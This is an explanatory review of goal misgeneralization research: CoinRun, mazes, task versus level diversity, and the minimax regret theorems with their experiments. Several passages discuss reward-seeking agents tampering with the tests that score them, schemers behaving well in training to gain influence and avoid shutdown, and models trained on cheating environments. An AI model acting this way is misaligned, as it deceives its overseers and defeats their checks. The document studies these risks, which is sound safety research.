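# Does varied training cure narrow proxy goals while strengthening a general drive to succeed?

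## Goal misgeneralization, the CoinRun experiment and two kinds of variety

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings and acts, and a scoring rule assigns each action a number, called the reward. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a single attempt at a game level. If an agent collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, its return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between zero and one that makes later rewards count for less. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. In most current systems, a neural network implements the policy, and training adjusts the network so that actions followed by a high return become more likely.

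Designers write the reward function, which expresses the goal they intend the agent to pursue (the true goal), and choose the situations in which the agent practises. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls one fully specified situation, such as a single maze layout, a level. The training distribution sets how often each level comes up. Two policies that behave the same on the training levels earn the same return, even if they would behave differently elsewhere, so return gives no basis for choosing between them.

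Abdel Sadek and colleagues illustrate goal misgeneralization with a mouse that earns reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. Going to the corner is then a proxy goal, because it leads to much the same behaviour as the true goal in most training levels but quite different behaviour once the cheese moves. A level offers no training signal against the proxy if every policy that is best for reaching the corner is also best for reaching the cheese. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal loses reward under the true goal. When such levels are missing or rare, training can produce an agent that navigates new mazes well but ignores the cheese. This is called goal misgeneralization because the agent stays competent in new situations but acts as if pursuing a proxy goal.

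Goal misgeneralization differs from the better-known failure of specification gaming, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the reward its designers wrote. In CoinRun, the reward was correct in every level the agent saw, but pursuing a different goal earned the same reward.

### CoinRun

CoinRun is a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents play levels they have not trained on. A character starts at the far left and a coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles between them that kill the character on contact. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. A generator builds each level from a number called a seed, so researchers can create as many different levels as they like.

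Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the game to test an agent's goals. They trained the agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always at the end. Then they tested it on newly generated levels with the coin in a random but reachable spot. The agent still avoided the obstacles and got through the levels. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but it often missed it and carried on to the right-hand end. The researchers called this an objective robustness failure, then renamed it goal misgeneralization in the 2022 version, which has Langosco as first author.

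The "goal" of reaching the end is a description of this agent's behaviour. Koch and colleagues adopt the philosophical idea of the intentional stance, on which a system has a goal if describing it as having one helps to predict what it does. They do not assume that the network represents the goal internally.

The experiment depends on telling an agent with the wrong goal from an incompetent one, so the researchers counted the two kinds of failure separately. An agent that died or got stuck had failed in competence; an agent that reached the end of the level without the coin had failed in its goal. Later replications help explain the episodes in which the agent did get the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, made the coin invisible and found that their agent earned almost the same reward as before, so it had been hitting coins by chance. Armstrong, Maranhão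 and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, compared a trained agent with a crude script that only moved right, sometimes jumping. On levels with a randomly placed coin, the agent got the coin in 59.13% and the script in 55.50%. Avoiding monsters and lava could plausibly account for the difference. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

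The 2022 version of the experiment also investigated what the proxy was. The training algorithm uses two components, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. If the actor were also aiming for the wall, the agent should have stopped there, but it went straight through in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. "Move right" therefore describes the policy better than "reach the wall", though both fit the agent's behavior when the wall was solid. Any name for a proxy goal is a similar guess, because the agent's behavior in a new kind of level might fit a different goal better.

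### What the extra coins did

Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed at random 1, 2, 5 or 10% of the time. The more often the coin moved in training, the less often the agent ran past it in the test. Random placement 2% of the time greatly reduced goal failures but did not eliminate them.

The 2% figure overstates how much of the training counted against running right, because a randomly placed coin often lies on the way and an agent that only runs right still collects it. If the 59% from the Armstrong replication is a fair guide, such an agent would have missed the coin in about four in ten of the randomized levels, or under 1% of training. This is a rough estimate across two separate experiments, but it gives an idea of how little contrary evidence was needed.

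The coin also didn't have to appear everywhere during training. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm, agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in the level. Armstrong and colleagues gave their system even less information, showing it levels with moved coins but no reward information from them. The system formed two hypotheses about what the reward had been for, and one bit of human feedback settled which was right. After further training on its own estimate of the reward, it got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

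The original agent failed even though it had trained on 100,000 different levels. Their layouts and obstacles varied, but the coin was always at the end wall, so running right worked as well as seeking the coin. Another million levels of the same kind would not have distinguished the two goals. Variety helped when the coin was no longer always at the wall, and a small amount of that variety helped a lot.

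Varying the coin's position largely removed the goal misgeneralization, but variety in the level layouts had helped make it possible. Koch and colleagues list, among the preconditions for the failure, a training environment diverse enough to teach robust skills. An agent that practises on a handful of levels tends to memorize sequences of moves and cannot cope with a new level, so it takes varied training to produce an agent competent enough to pursue the wrong goal.

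The same researchers found the pattern in three other settings. In a maze where the cheese always lay in the upper right corner, the agent kept heading for that corner after the cheese had moved. Another maze agent learned to reach a yellow gem and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It went for the star, which matched the original target in colour but not in shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the preference for colour with a yellow line as the training target, and tested 100 agents trained from different random seeds. In the third setting, only opening a chest earned reward, and each chest used up a key. Training levels held twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. When the proportions were reversed, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chests, although half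 of the keys were now useless. It had learned to pursue keys, a means to the true goal, even when it had more than it could use.

Language models can misgeneralize in the same way as the CoinRun agent. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 of them. The rewards were correct, but the right answer was always option A. On 135 new questions with the answers shuffled, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, roughly the rate expected from guessing. A control model trained on the same questions with the answers shuffled got 67%. Models that picked wrong options could often still solve the problems. A language-model judge found that on about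 two-thirds of the questions, Qwen2.5-3B reached the correct answer in its written reasoning but picked a wrong option. A stricter check that only compared numbers found this on 19%. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept answering correctly, so an ambiguous reward can lead to this failure but doesn't always.

Mishra and colleagues also tried the remedy after the models had learned the proxy, training them for 200 more steps on shuffled answers. Some models recovered, but two runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of 50 questions from other subjects, compared with 24 to 32% for the control runs. The test is small, but it suggests that adding variety after a model has learned a proxy may not remove it everywhere it has spread.

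### A failure nobody designed

These experiments were all designed to produce the failure, but Shah and colleagues describe a case that arose unplanned. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changed from episode to episode. In training, a partner bot often accompanied the agent and visited the spheres correctly. The agent learned to follow the bot, which was a very good way to find the order. At test time, the researchers replaced the bot with an "anti-expert" that took a wrong order. The agent followed it too, repeatedly incurring penalties and doing worse than if it had moved randomly.

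Unlike the CoinRun agent, which got no sign during the test that anything was wrong, the sphere agent received its past reward as part of its observations, so it had evidence at every step that it was on the wrong track. But it had never trained with an unreliable partner, so it hadn't learned to treat that evidence as a reason to stop following the bot. The team that built the agent suggested training with a wider range of partners, which is the same kind of remedy as the extra coins in CoinRun.

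In another of their examples, an agent in a small grid world earned reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it, and shields protected it from attack. Monsters were almost always present in training episodes of 25 steps, so agents trained on these episodes learned to value shields. When run for 200 steps, these agents destroyed the monsters and then kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps. Longer episodes supplied the missing variety without anyone having to design a special level.

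This is encouraging if developers can guess what to vary. Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty is anticipating all the relevant kinds of diversity before deployment, since any feature that stayed fixed in training could matter.

### Level diversity and task diversity

The variety discussed so far is level diversity, in which the levels change but the goal stays fixed. The coin moved, but reaching it always earned the reward. Under task diversity, what earns reward also changes. For example, the agent must take the coin in one task, avoid it in another, and build a tower in the next. The agent therefore needs some way to know what counts as success in each task, such as a written instruction.

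The two kinds of variety affect a proxy goal differently. Level diversity penalizes a particular mistake, but it gives an agent that seeks the coin in every level no reason to pursue anything else. Task diversity prevents the agent from settling on coins, because whatever it carries over from one task to the next has to be rewarded in all of them.

The line between level diversity and task diversity depends partly on how one describes the reward. The sphere world has one goal if that goal is "visit the spheres in the correct order", but many if each order counts as a separate goal. One can describe any collection of tasks as the single goal "do what the instruction says". A useful test is whether an agent with a fixed preference for some concrete thing, such as coins or cheese, could do well throughout training. It could under level diversity but not under broad task diversity, which is why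 one might suspect that the agent learns something more general instead.

### Three things that "general goal pursuit" can mean

"General goal pursuit" is a loose term that covers search at run time, seeking success or reward in any task, and seeking power for long-term ends.

An agent that searches at run time compares possible moves or plans before it acts, rather than responding with a trained reflex. When this search arises inside the network through training, it is called learned search. A clear example comes from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined a Sokoban agent whose designers had built no planner into it. The study found plans forming in the agent's internal representations, and intervening on those plans changed what the agent did. The agent also did better when it had extra computation.

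Success-seeking and reward-seeking are defined by what the agent aims at. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a reward-seeking agent favours whatever actions it believes will lead to high reward. For example, if such an agent works out that a set of tests will score its program, it writes sound code when that seems the surest way to pass and alters the tests when that seems surer. The same motive would work just as well in an essay contest with a different grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and requires no roundabout reasoning. Whether real language models reason this way has to be measured.

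A model that seeks power for long-term ends also cares about what happens after the task is over. The standard example is the schemer, which performs well in training to gain influence for its own goals. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that has an undesired goal, knows that people may shut it down if it acts badly, and so behaves in training exactly as a well-intentioned model would. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* separates schemers from fitness-seekers, which pursue reward, or something else closely tied to being selected by training, as an end in itself rather than as a means to other goals.

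Learned search, goal misgeneralization and an interest in reward are separate things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others, though writers on the subject often conflate them. The Sokoban agent plans how to move boxes, but that finding does not suggest that it is interested in reward as such, or in influence over the people who run it. An agent can use search to pursue a narrow proxy as readily as a broad aim. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a good model of the world and a biased idea of what is rewarding, and points out that a better model of the world could make goal misgeneralization worse, since the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong thing. Goal misgeneralization can also occur without search. Koch and colleagues state that their experiments do not demonstrate learned search, and a policy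 of moving right hardly requires any.

A large enough collection of local habits can also look like a single reward-seeking motive. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (2026) reports on two large language models trained on many coding environments that rewarded cheating, chosen in part to make the cheats as diverse as possible. The models acquired many tricks and a slight drive to use them over honest attempts, and they sometimes found new tricks in new environments. The experimenters nevertheless judged that the models had not acquired a general disposition.

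The step from reward-seeking to power-seeking is the most contested. In the behavioral selection model, a motivation need not involve a coherent long-term goal. Its example is the motivation that an opening bracket in code should have a closing one. A system that cares only about its score in the current episode has no obvious use for influence next year. But the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who considers schemers the most frightening class of model, warns that models that seek reward only within the episode could also plausibly try to seize control. An attempt to seize control therefore would not show whether a model was a schemer or a reward-seeker, and good behaviour in training would not rule out a schemer.

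### The cure thesis and the amplifier thesis

The two claims about varied training are compatible because one is mainly about variety in levels and the other is mainly about variety in tasks.

The cure thesis holds that training on enough distinguishing levels removes narrow proxy goals, because an agent that pursues the proxy in those levels earns less reward than one that pursues the true goal. A more ambitious version would find those levels automatically by looking for high regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. This version relies on the reward being correct in the levels it finds.

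According to the amplifier thesis, training on many tasks with different rewards favours whatever helps in all of them, which could be search, an interest in success as such, or a desire for influence. The more thoroughly this variety removes attachments to particular things like coins and corners, the more of what remains would be general goal pursuit, in one sense or another.

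## The minimax regret theorems and what they leave out

The more ambitious version of the cure thesis, in which an algorithm itself finds the levels that expose a proxy goal, depends on two proofs by Abdel Sadek and colleagues. The first shows that an agent can earn almost the best possible average return in training while pursuing a proxy at the expense of the true goal. The second shows that, under some strong assumptions, an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum cannot sacrifice the true goal in this way.

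### Regret and distinguishing levels

Write π for a policy, θ for a level, and V(π, θ) for the return the policy can expect in that level. The policy's regret in the level is

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. If the best possible return in a maze is 1 and the mouse earns 0.3, its regret is 0.7. If walls seal off the cheese completely, every policy earns 0, so every policy has zero regret. The regret for a distribution of levels is the average over those levels, weighted by how often each one comes up.

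The theorems add a threshold, C, to the definition of a distinguishing level. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than C. It is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy also achieves the best true return. Every level is one or the other when C is zero, but when C is larger, some levels are neither, because a policy that is optimal for the proxy can lose some true return there, though never more than C.

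Because of the words "at least one", a level can count as distinguishing without exposing every agent that has the proxy goal. Suppose walls cut the mouse off from the top-left corner but not from the cheese. No policy can reach the corner, so all policies are equally good for the proxy goal. The level counts as distinguishing because a mouse that sits still loses reward, but a corner-seeking mouse might happen to eat the cheese instead.

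Abdel Sadek and colleagues model deployment as a change in how often each level comes up. In training, a share α of the levels are C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, the C-distinguishing share rises to β. The dangerous case is when α is near zero and β is near one, because pursuing the proxy then almost never hurts performance on the intended goal until the agent is deployed.

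### How a proxy goal survives training on average return

Domain randomization trains for a high average return on a fixed distribution of levels. Real training rarely finds the best policy, so the theorem considers every policy whose average return is within a small tolerance ε of the best, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, at least one of these policies is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment but falls short of the best true return there by more than βC.

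The proof constructs such a policy. In each non-distinguishing level, the policy does whatever is best for the proxy, which by definition is also best for the true goal. In each distinguishing level, it follows a proxy-optimal course of action that loses more than C. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training levels, and the policy loses at most 1 in each, so its average training loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, distinguishing levels make up a share β, so its average loss is more than βC.

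For example, let α and ε both be 0.01 and let β be 0.95. Suppose a corner-seeking mouse scores 1 on ordinary levels and 0 on distinguishing ones, where a score of 1 is possible. It averages 0.99 in training, just within the tolerance, and 0.05 in deployment.

More distinguishing levels would have helped. A policy that loses L on average in the distinguishing levels of training, and nothing elsewhere, has an overall loss of αL. It stays within the tolerance only if L is at most ε/α. With α at 0.01, that limit is 1, which rules out no policy. With α at 0.1, the limit is 0.1, and the corner-seeking mouse exceeds it. A fixed distribution can therefore be enough if the designers know which levels to add and add plenty of them.

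The theorem shows only that a bad policy can pass, not how likely training is to find it. In CoinRun, moving 2% of the coins mostly removed the agent's habit of running right, even though the habit probably reduced its return by less than 1%. Learning algorithms don't pick at random from policies that score almost equally well, and they sometimes do better than the theorem's worst case.

### Where the regret game came from

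The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the minimax regret rule in 1951. Under this rule, a person facing uncertainty chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) turned the rule into a way of training agents. Designers specify what can vary, such as the positions of the walls and the goal, and an algorithm called the adversary chooses the settings.

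An adversary that only tries to make the agent fail can succeed by building mazes nobody can solve, from which the agent learns nothing. Rewarding the adversary for regret avoids this, because an unsolvable maze produces none. But regret depends on the best possible return, which is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues estimated it by training a second agent, the antagonist, in the same mazes. The adversary's reward was the antagonist's return minus that of the main agent, the protagonist, so it gained by building mazes that the antagonist could solve and the protagonist could not. If the agents are also rewarded for speed, the adversary gains most from the easiest maze the protagonist still fails, so the mazes get harder as the protagonist improves.

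They called the method PAIRED and proved that it yields a minimax regret policy if it reaches an equilibrium. The proof treats the antagonist and adversary as one player whose gain is the protagonist's loss, then applies the minimax theorem for such two-player games. Training isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, because agents that learn at the same time may keep changing in response to one another. In experiments, the protagonists solved a labyrinth unlike their training mazes in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against an adversary that only lowered their return and 0% for agents trained by domain randomization.

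Dennis and colleagues wanted agents to perform well in new situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw that the same game could expose a wrong goal. They also proved that an adversary that only lowers the agent's return doesn't protect against wrong goals. If the best possible return on the worst levels is zero, the agent satisfies the training objective whatever it does on other levels, so an agent that ignores the cheese meets that objective as well as one that eats it.

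### Why near-minimal regret rules out the proxy

The central theorem applies to policies whose worst-case expected regret is within ε of the lowest achievable. Every such policy achieves a return within ε of the best possible in deployment, however rare distinguishing levels were in training.

The proof has three steps:

1. The deployment distribution is one of those the adversary could have chosen, so the policy's regret there cannot exceed its worst-case regret.
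2. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. An agent that observes which level it is in can follow the best policy for that level, so a single policy can combine the best behaviour for every level.
3. The policy's regret in deployment is therefore at most ε. Since one policy can be optimal in every level, this regret is exactly the gap between the agent's average return and the best average possible.

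In the example, the adversary can ignore the 1% share and pick only distinguishing levels. The corner-seeking mouse then has a regret of 1, while a mouse that always takes the shortest path to the cheese has a regret of 0. With a tolerance of 0.01, minimax regret rules out the corner-seeker. The adversary could also choose any one maze every time, so an acceptable policy can have a regret of at most 0.01 in every maze.

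The proof holds whatever the proxy goal is. This is a considerable strength, because the designers don't have to guess whether the agent has learned to pursue corners, yellow objects or something they have no name for. If a habit causes more than ε of regret in some level the adversary can choose, the policy fails the test.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse. Any policy that comes within ε of the best return on every possible distribution of levels has worst-case regret within ε of the minimum. Other training methods might find such policies, but those policies would also meet this regret bound.

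### The levels must be available and the reward correct

The guarantee covers only levels the adversary can choose. If a CoinRun generator can only put the coin at the end wall, an agent that always runs right can have zero regret in every level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that simulators and learned world models can supply a very wide range of situations. If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, they suggest looking to other assumptions and cite work on agents that recognize unfamiliar situations and ask an expert for help.

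The reward must also be right in the distinguishing levels. This is hard to ensure, because designers are least likely to have checked the reward in the rare and peculiar situations that the adversary will select. Suppose a bug in one maze registers a collision with a certain wall as ten pieces of cheese. A mouse that fetches the real cheese there has high measured regret, since it could have scored far more by hitting the wall. The adversary would choose this maze repeatedly until the mouse learned to hit the wall. Under domain randomization, the bug might rarely have come up.

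*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a review of how AI systems find unintended solutions, describes two overlapping sources of these solutions. Sometimes the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing. In other cases the rule is reasonable, but the environment has a glitch or an omission that lets the agent bypass the challenge. For the regret theorem, either problem is enough to stop measured return from reflecting what the designers wanted.

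One response is to extend minimax regret to uncertainty about the reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes this as future work for cases where designers have a flawed reward and don't know how closely it correlates with the true one. Training would minimize the worst regret over the possible correlations. The main difficulty is estimating how often a policy visits each situation. The method would also cover only errors that a correlation can describe, and the maze with the faulty wall may not involve such an error.

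### When the agent cannot tell which level it is in

The second step of the proof requires the agent to observe the level. If it can't, a single policy may be unable to do well on every level, and even the best policy may have some unavoidable regret.

Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, illustrate the problem with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is at the left end of one and the right end of the other. Reaching it earns 1 and choosing the wrong end earns −1. Across the two mazes, the agent can do no better than guess, which gives an average return of 0 and a regret of 1. The agent also faces ordinary mazes that it can recognize and solve, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing to reach it earns nothing.

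The adversary chooses the mazes with the highest regret, so it keeps choosing the two T-mazes, each half the time, although the agent has nothing left to learn there. Regret in an ordinary maze never exceeds 0.9, so those mazes drop out of training. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. An agent can ignore the goal in every ordinary maze and still minimize its worst-case regret, so it could also pursue a proxy goal there.

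Abdel Sadek and colleagues adjust their bound to allow for this. The new bound puts the agent's return in deployment within ε + g of the best that a policy with the same limited view could earn. The term g is the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the regret that no policy can avoid on the deployment levels. If deployment consists only of ordinary mazes, g is 1 − 0 = 1. The best return in those mazes is only 0.9, so even an agent that earns nothing would satisfy the bound. If the unavoidable regret in deployment is as high as in the adversary's worst case, g is zero and the original bound applies.

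To repair this, Beukman and colleagues propose a method that finds a minimax regret policy, holds its behaviour fixed in every sequence of events that can occur in the levels the adversary chose, and then minimizes the worst regret over the remaining levels. It repeats this until it has covered every level. In the example, the agent would go on guessing in the T-mazes and then learn to solve the ordinary ones. No round raises the worst regret on the remaining levels. Covering every level is infeasible in practice, so a real training run would stop after some number of rounds.

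### How good the adversary is and how much ε allows

The theorem assumes an adversary that always finds the levels with the highest regret. If the adversary and agent reach only an approximate equilibrium, in which the adversary's choice falls short of the maximum regret by at most δ, the bound loosens from ε to ε + δ, so a small error by the adversary weakens the guarantee only slightly.

The harder problem is measuring regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out that calculating it exactly in a complex environment requires the optimal policy, so practical methods use rough substitutes. An estimate based on past returns will show little regret in a level where no agent has yet earned a high return, so the adversary may skip a level that would have exposed the proxy. In maze experiments, the regret-based methods mostly beat domain randomization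 but did not always prevent goal misgeneralization.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect this to improve as AI does, since more capable systems should also make more capable adversaries. It is reasonable to hope that such adversaries would find more of the neglected levels. But they would also be better at finding levels where the reward is wrong, so the quality of the reward would matter more.

It also matters how bad a loss of ε is. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object to measuring an agent only against the best possible outcome, because this doesn't distinguish a disappointing result from a disastrous one. They propose two other points of comparison. Baseline value is the value of the outcome if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value is, roughly, the value of a world whose state is unrelated to what people want, as if the benefits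 of past human effort had disappeared. Under their definition, performance becomes more catastrophic as it falls from the baseline towards the orthogonal value.

Suppose an ideal agent could achieve so much that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the world without an agent scores 0.005 and the orthogonal value is 0.001. An agent with a regret of 0.01 would score at least 0.99 and leave everyone far better off. Now suppose the worst outcomes are so bad that the world without an agent scores 0.995 and the orthogonal value is 0.99. The same regret now allows a score of 0.99, which Marklund and colleagues would count as fully catastrophic. The theorem holds in both cases, so a small ε is reassuring only if we know which outcomes the scores represent.

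### Why regret cannot separate the true goal from seeking reward

Even if all these assumptions hold, minimax regret cannot rule out one alternative goal, getting reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their definitions.

One candidate proxy goal is "get as much reward as possible." By assumption, the reward in every trainable level correctly expresses the true goal, so a policy that is optimal for getting reward is also optimal for the true goal. Every trainable level is therefore non-distinguishing for this pair of goals. If an agent seeks reward competently, the adversary has no regret to find, and training on more levels of the same kind would not correct the agent's goal.

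In the theorems, a policy is only a rule that gives the probability of each action in each level and state. If a mouse that wants cheese acts exactly like a mouse that wants reward and knows that cheese brings it, the two follow the same policy. The theorems do not represent the difference in their motives. They guarantee good behaviour within the set of levels, which is compatible with any motive that produces it, including the motives of fitness-seekers and schemers.

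Adding levels in which an agent could tamper with the grader, for example by altering the tests that score its program, does not give an agent that cares about sound programs an advantage over a reward-seeker, which cares about its score. If the designers catch the tampering and withhold the reward, honest work earns the most reward, so a well-informed reward-seeker does honest work. If they miss it, tampering earns more, the reward is no longer correct, and the adversary steers the agent towards tampering.

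A reward-seeker with mistaken beliefs is easier to catch. If it tampers because it wrongly expects to get away with it, it loses reward, and the adversary can return to that level until the behaviour changes. Training might then weaken the agent's interest in reward. But the agent could remove the loss just as well by learning that the designers check the tests, and it would still seek reward.

As long as deployment stays within the trained levels and the reward there is correct, the agent's motive makes no difference to how well it serves the true goal. The motive starts to matter outside those levels, where the regret theorem places no limit on what the agent does. For example, if the agent can change its own score without anyone noticing, the reward-seeker has a reason to change it, while the cheese-seeker still has a reason to fetch cheese.

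None of this implies that minimax regret makes reward-seeking likely. In a maze where cheese is always the goal, wanting cheese also passes the test, and it may be easier to learn. Which of these motives an agent learns depends on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to favour some solutions over others that score equally well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave this bias out of their model. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies it in a toy setting where agents learn to pursue one object, or two different objects in successive stages of training. The paper models their goals with a few hidden variables that change predictably during training, an idea from psychological theories of how animals learn associations. Its agents are trained to pursue objects, so it does not show when an agent would learn to pursue reward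 itself.

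## The minimax regret experiments in three mazes

The regret theorem assumes an adversary that always finds the worst levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested today's imperfect adversaries. They trained agents in three kinds of maze and controlled how often distinguishing levels appeared. Regret-based training usually prevented goal misgeneralization with far fewer distinguishing levels than domain randomization needed. In one kind of maze, though, one regret-based method did worse than domain randomization.

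### The three mazes

In all three mazes, a mouse moves one square at a time around a 13-by-13 grid. Each square has a 25% chance of being a wall, and an episode lasts at most 128 steps. The agent sees the whole maze, which is always enough to identify the level. The reward is correct in every maze, so the experiments test whether the adversary can find the right levels, but not what happens when it finds a level with a faulty reward.

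Cheese in the Corner is the example from the theory, and its proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner. The cheese is in that corner in non-distinguishing levels and on a random open square in distinguishing levels.

Cheese on a Dish adds a dish to the maze. Only the cheese earns reward, but touching either object ends the episode. The cheese sits on the dish in non-distinguishing levels, but the two are usually apart in distinguishing levels, and a mouse that goes to the dish then gets nothing. The researchers deliberately made the dish more conspicuous than the cheese. The agent's observation is a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of thing, and six grids mark the dish while only one marks the cheese.

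Keys and Chests adapts the game in which Koch and colleagues' agent collected keys it could not use. The mouse earns a reward of 1 for each chest it opens with a key. Non-distinguishing levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The proxy goal is to collect keys for their own sake. The labels "distinguishing" and "non-distinguishing" are only approximate, because whether a detour to fetch a key is worthwhile depends on the layout.

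The researchers varied α, the share of training levels that were distinguishing levels, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They also used α = 0 and α = 1 for comparison. Then they tested every agent on distinguishing levels.

### How each method chooses its levels

Domain randomization repeatedly draws a fresh batch of levels from the training distribution, has the agent play them and updates the network. If α is 1%, about 1% of the levels are distinguishing throughout training, however badly the agent does on them.

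Robust prioritized level replay, or PLR⊥, keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels and alternates between two kinds of round:

1. It generates new levels from the same distribution and has the agent play them without learning. It estimates the agent's regret in each one and keeps the levels with the highest estimates in the buffer.
2. It draws levels from the buffer, favouring those with high estimates, trains the agent on them and updates the estimates.

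PLR⊥ can therefore repeat a useful level many times, but only after the generator has happened to produce it.

ACCEL, short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels", adds a third step. After each round of training, it makes altered copies of the levels it has just used and estimates the agent's regret on the copies. In the main experiments, ACCEL made 12 small edits to each copy, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square. None of these edits could turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. ACCEL therefore relied on the generator to produce a distinguishing level, but could then fill its buffer with variants of it.

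The agents trained for the same number of steps under each method. The regret-based methods also required playing levels just to score them, which roughly doubled the running time.

Both PLR⊥ and ACCEL need an estimate of regret, and the researchers tried two. Each takes a value for the best possible return in a level and subtracts the agent's current average return. The "max-latest" estimator uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level. The "oracle-latest" estimator calculates the true maximum. In the cheese mazes it finds the shortest path, and in Keys and Chests it compares 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. This calculation is rarely possible outside toy environments, so the oracle stands in for better estimators that might exist in future.

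The oracle and max-latest estimates of regret can differ widely on the levels that matter most. If a corner-seeking mouse has never reached the cheese in a maze, the oracle estimate is close to 1, while the max-latest estimate is 0 until the mouse happens to reach the cheese.

### Results in the cheese mazes

Domain randomization needed about 10% distinguishing levels to prevent goal misgeneralization in Cheese in the Corner, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. With smaller shares, the agents still scored well on non-distinguishing levels. On the test levels they earned little reward but were good at reaching the corner or the dish, so they were competent but had learned the wrong goal.

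In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of the generated levels were distinguishing levels, and some succeeded with a smaller share. ACCEL with the oracle succeeded in all three mazes at every positive share tested, down to 1 in 100,000. A rough calculation from the training settings suggests that at that lowest share, the generator would have produced only about 16 distinguishing levels in an entire cheese-maze run. ACCEL could succeed with so few because it kept copying them.

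The researchers also recorded which levels the adversaries chose. In the cheese mazes, distinguishing levels appeared more often in training than in the underlying distribution, as the theory predicts. But the rarer they were in that distribution, the fewer the adversary used, and most of the methods failed when they were rarer than some threshold. Neither PLR⊥ nor this version of ACCEL can amplify distinguishing levels that the generator never produces.

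Because good average scores could hide failures, the researchers also tested agents in one maze layout with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Agents trained with the more advanced methods did well in more of the positions, but some agents still did poorly in certain positions. This check covered only one training run for each setting, but the failures show that those agents had not come close to minimax regret.

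### Why one maze needed 10% and another 1%

The theorem about average return doesn't explain this difference, because it only establishes when a bad policy could pass. Part of the explanation is how easily the network learns the proxy. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the dish in one grid instead of six, all the methods became fairly robust, even with few distinguishing levels. Adding dish grids made domain randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

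Designers therefore can't safely assume that moving the coin in 2% of training levels, which largely sufficed in CoinRun, is a guide to other environments. How much contrary evidence an agent needs depends on what its network learns easily, which designers often can't tell in advance. The regret-based methods depended less on this, which is a real advantage.

Training for longer helped domain randomization a little. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1% of the levels were distinguishing levels, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. With even fewer distinguishing levels, they still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods had done after 200 million.

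### What the adversary can change and what it aims for

Another set of experiments changed the edits that ACCEL could make. When the last edit placed the cheese at random, ACCEL filled its buffer with distinguishing levels even if the generator never produced any, so it could prevent goal misgeneralization at α = 0. The designers didn't have to identify the corner as a proxy, but they did have to make the cheese's position editable, which is easy in a maze because one can list everything that varies.

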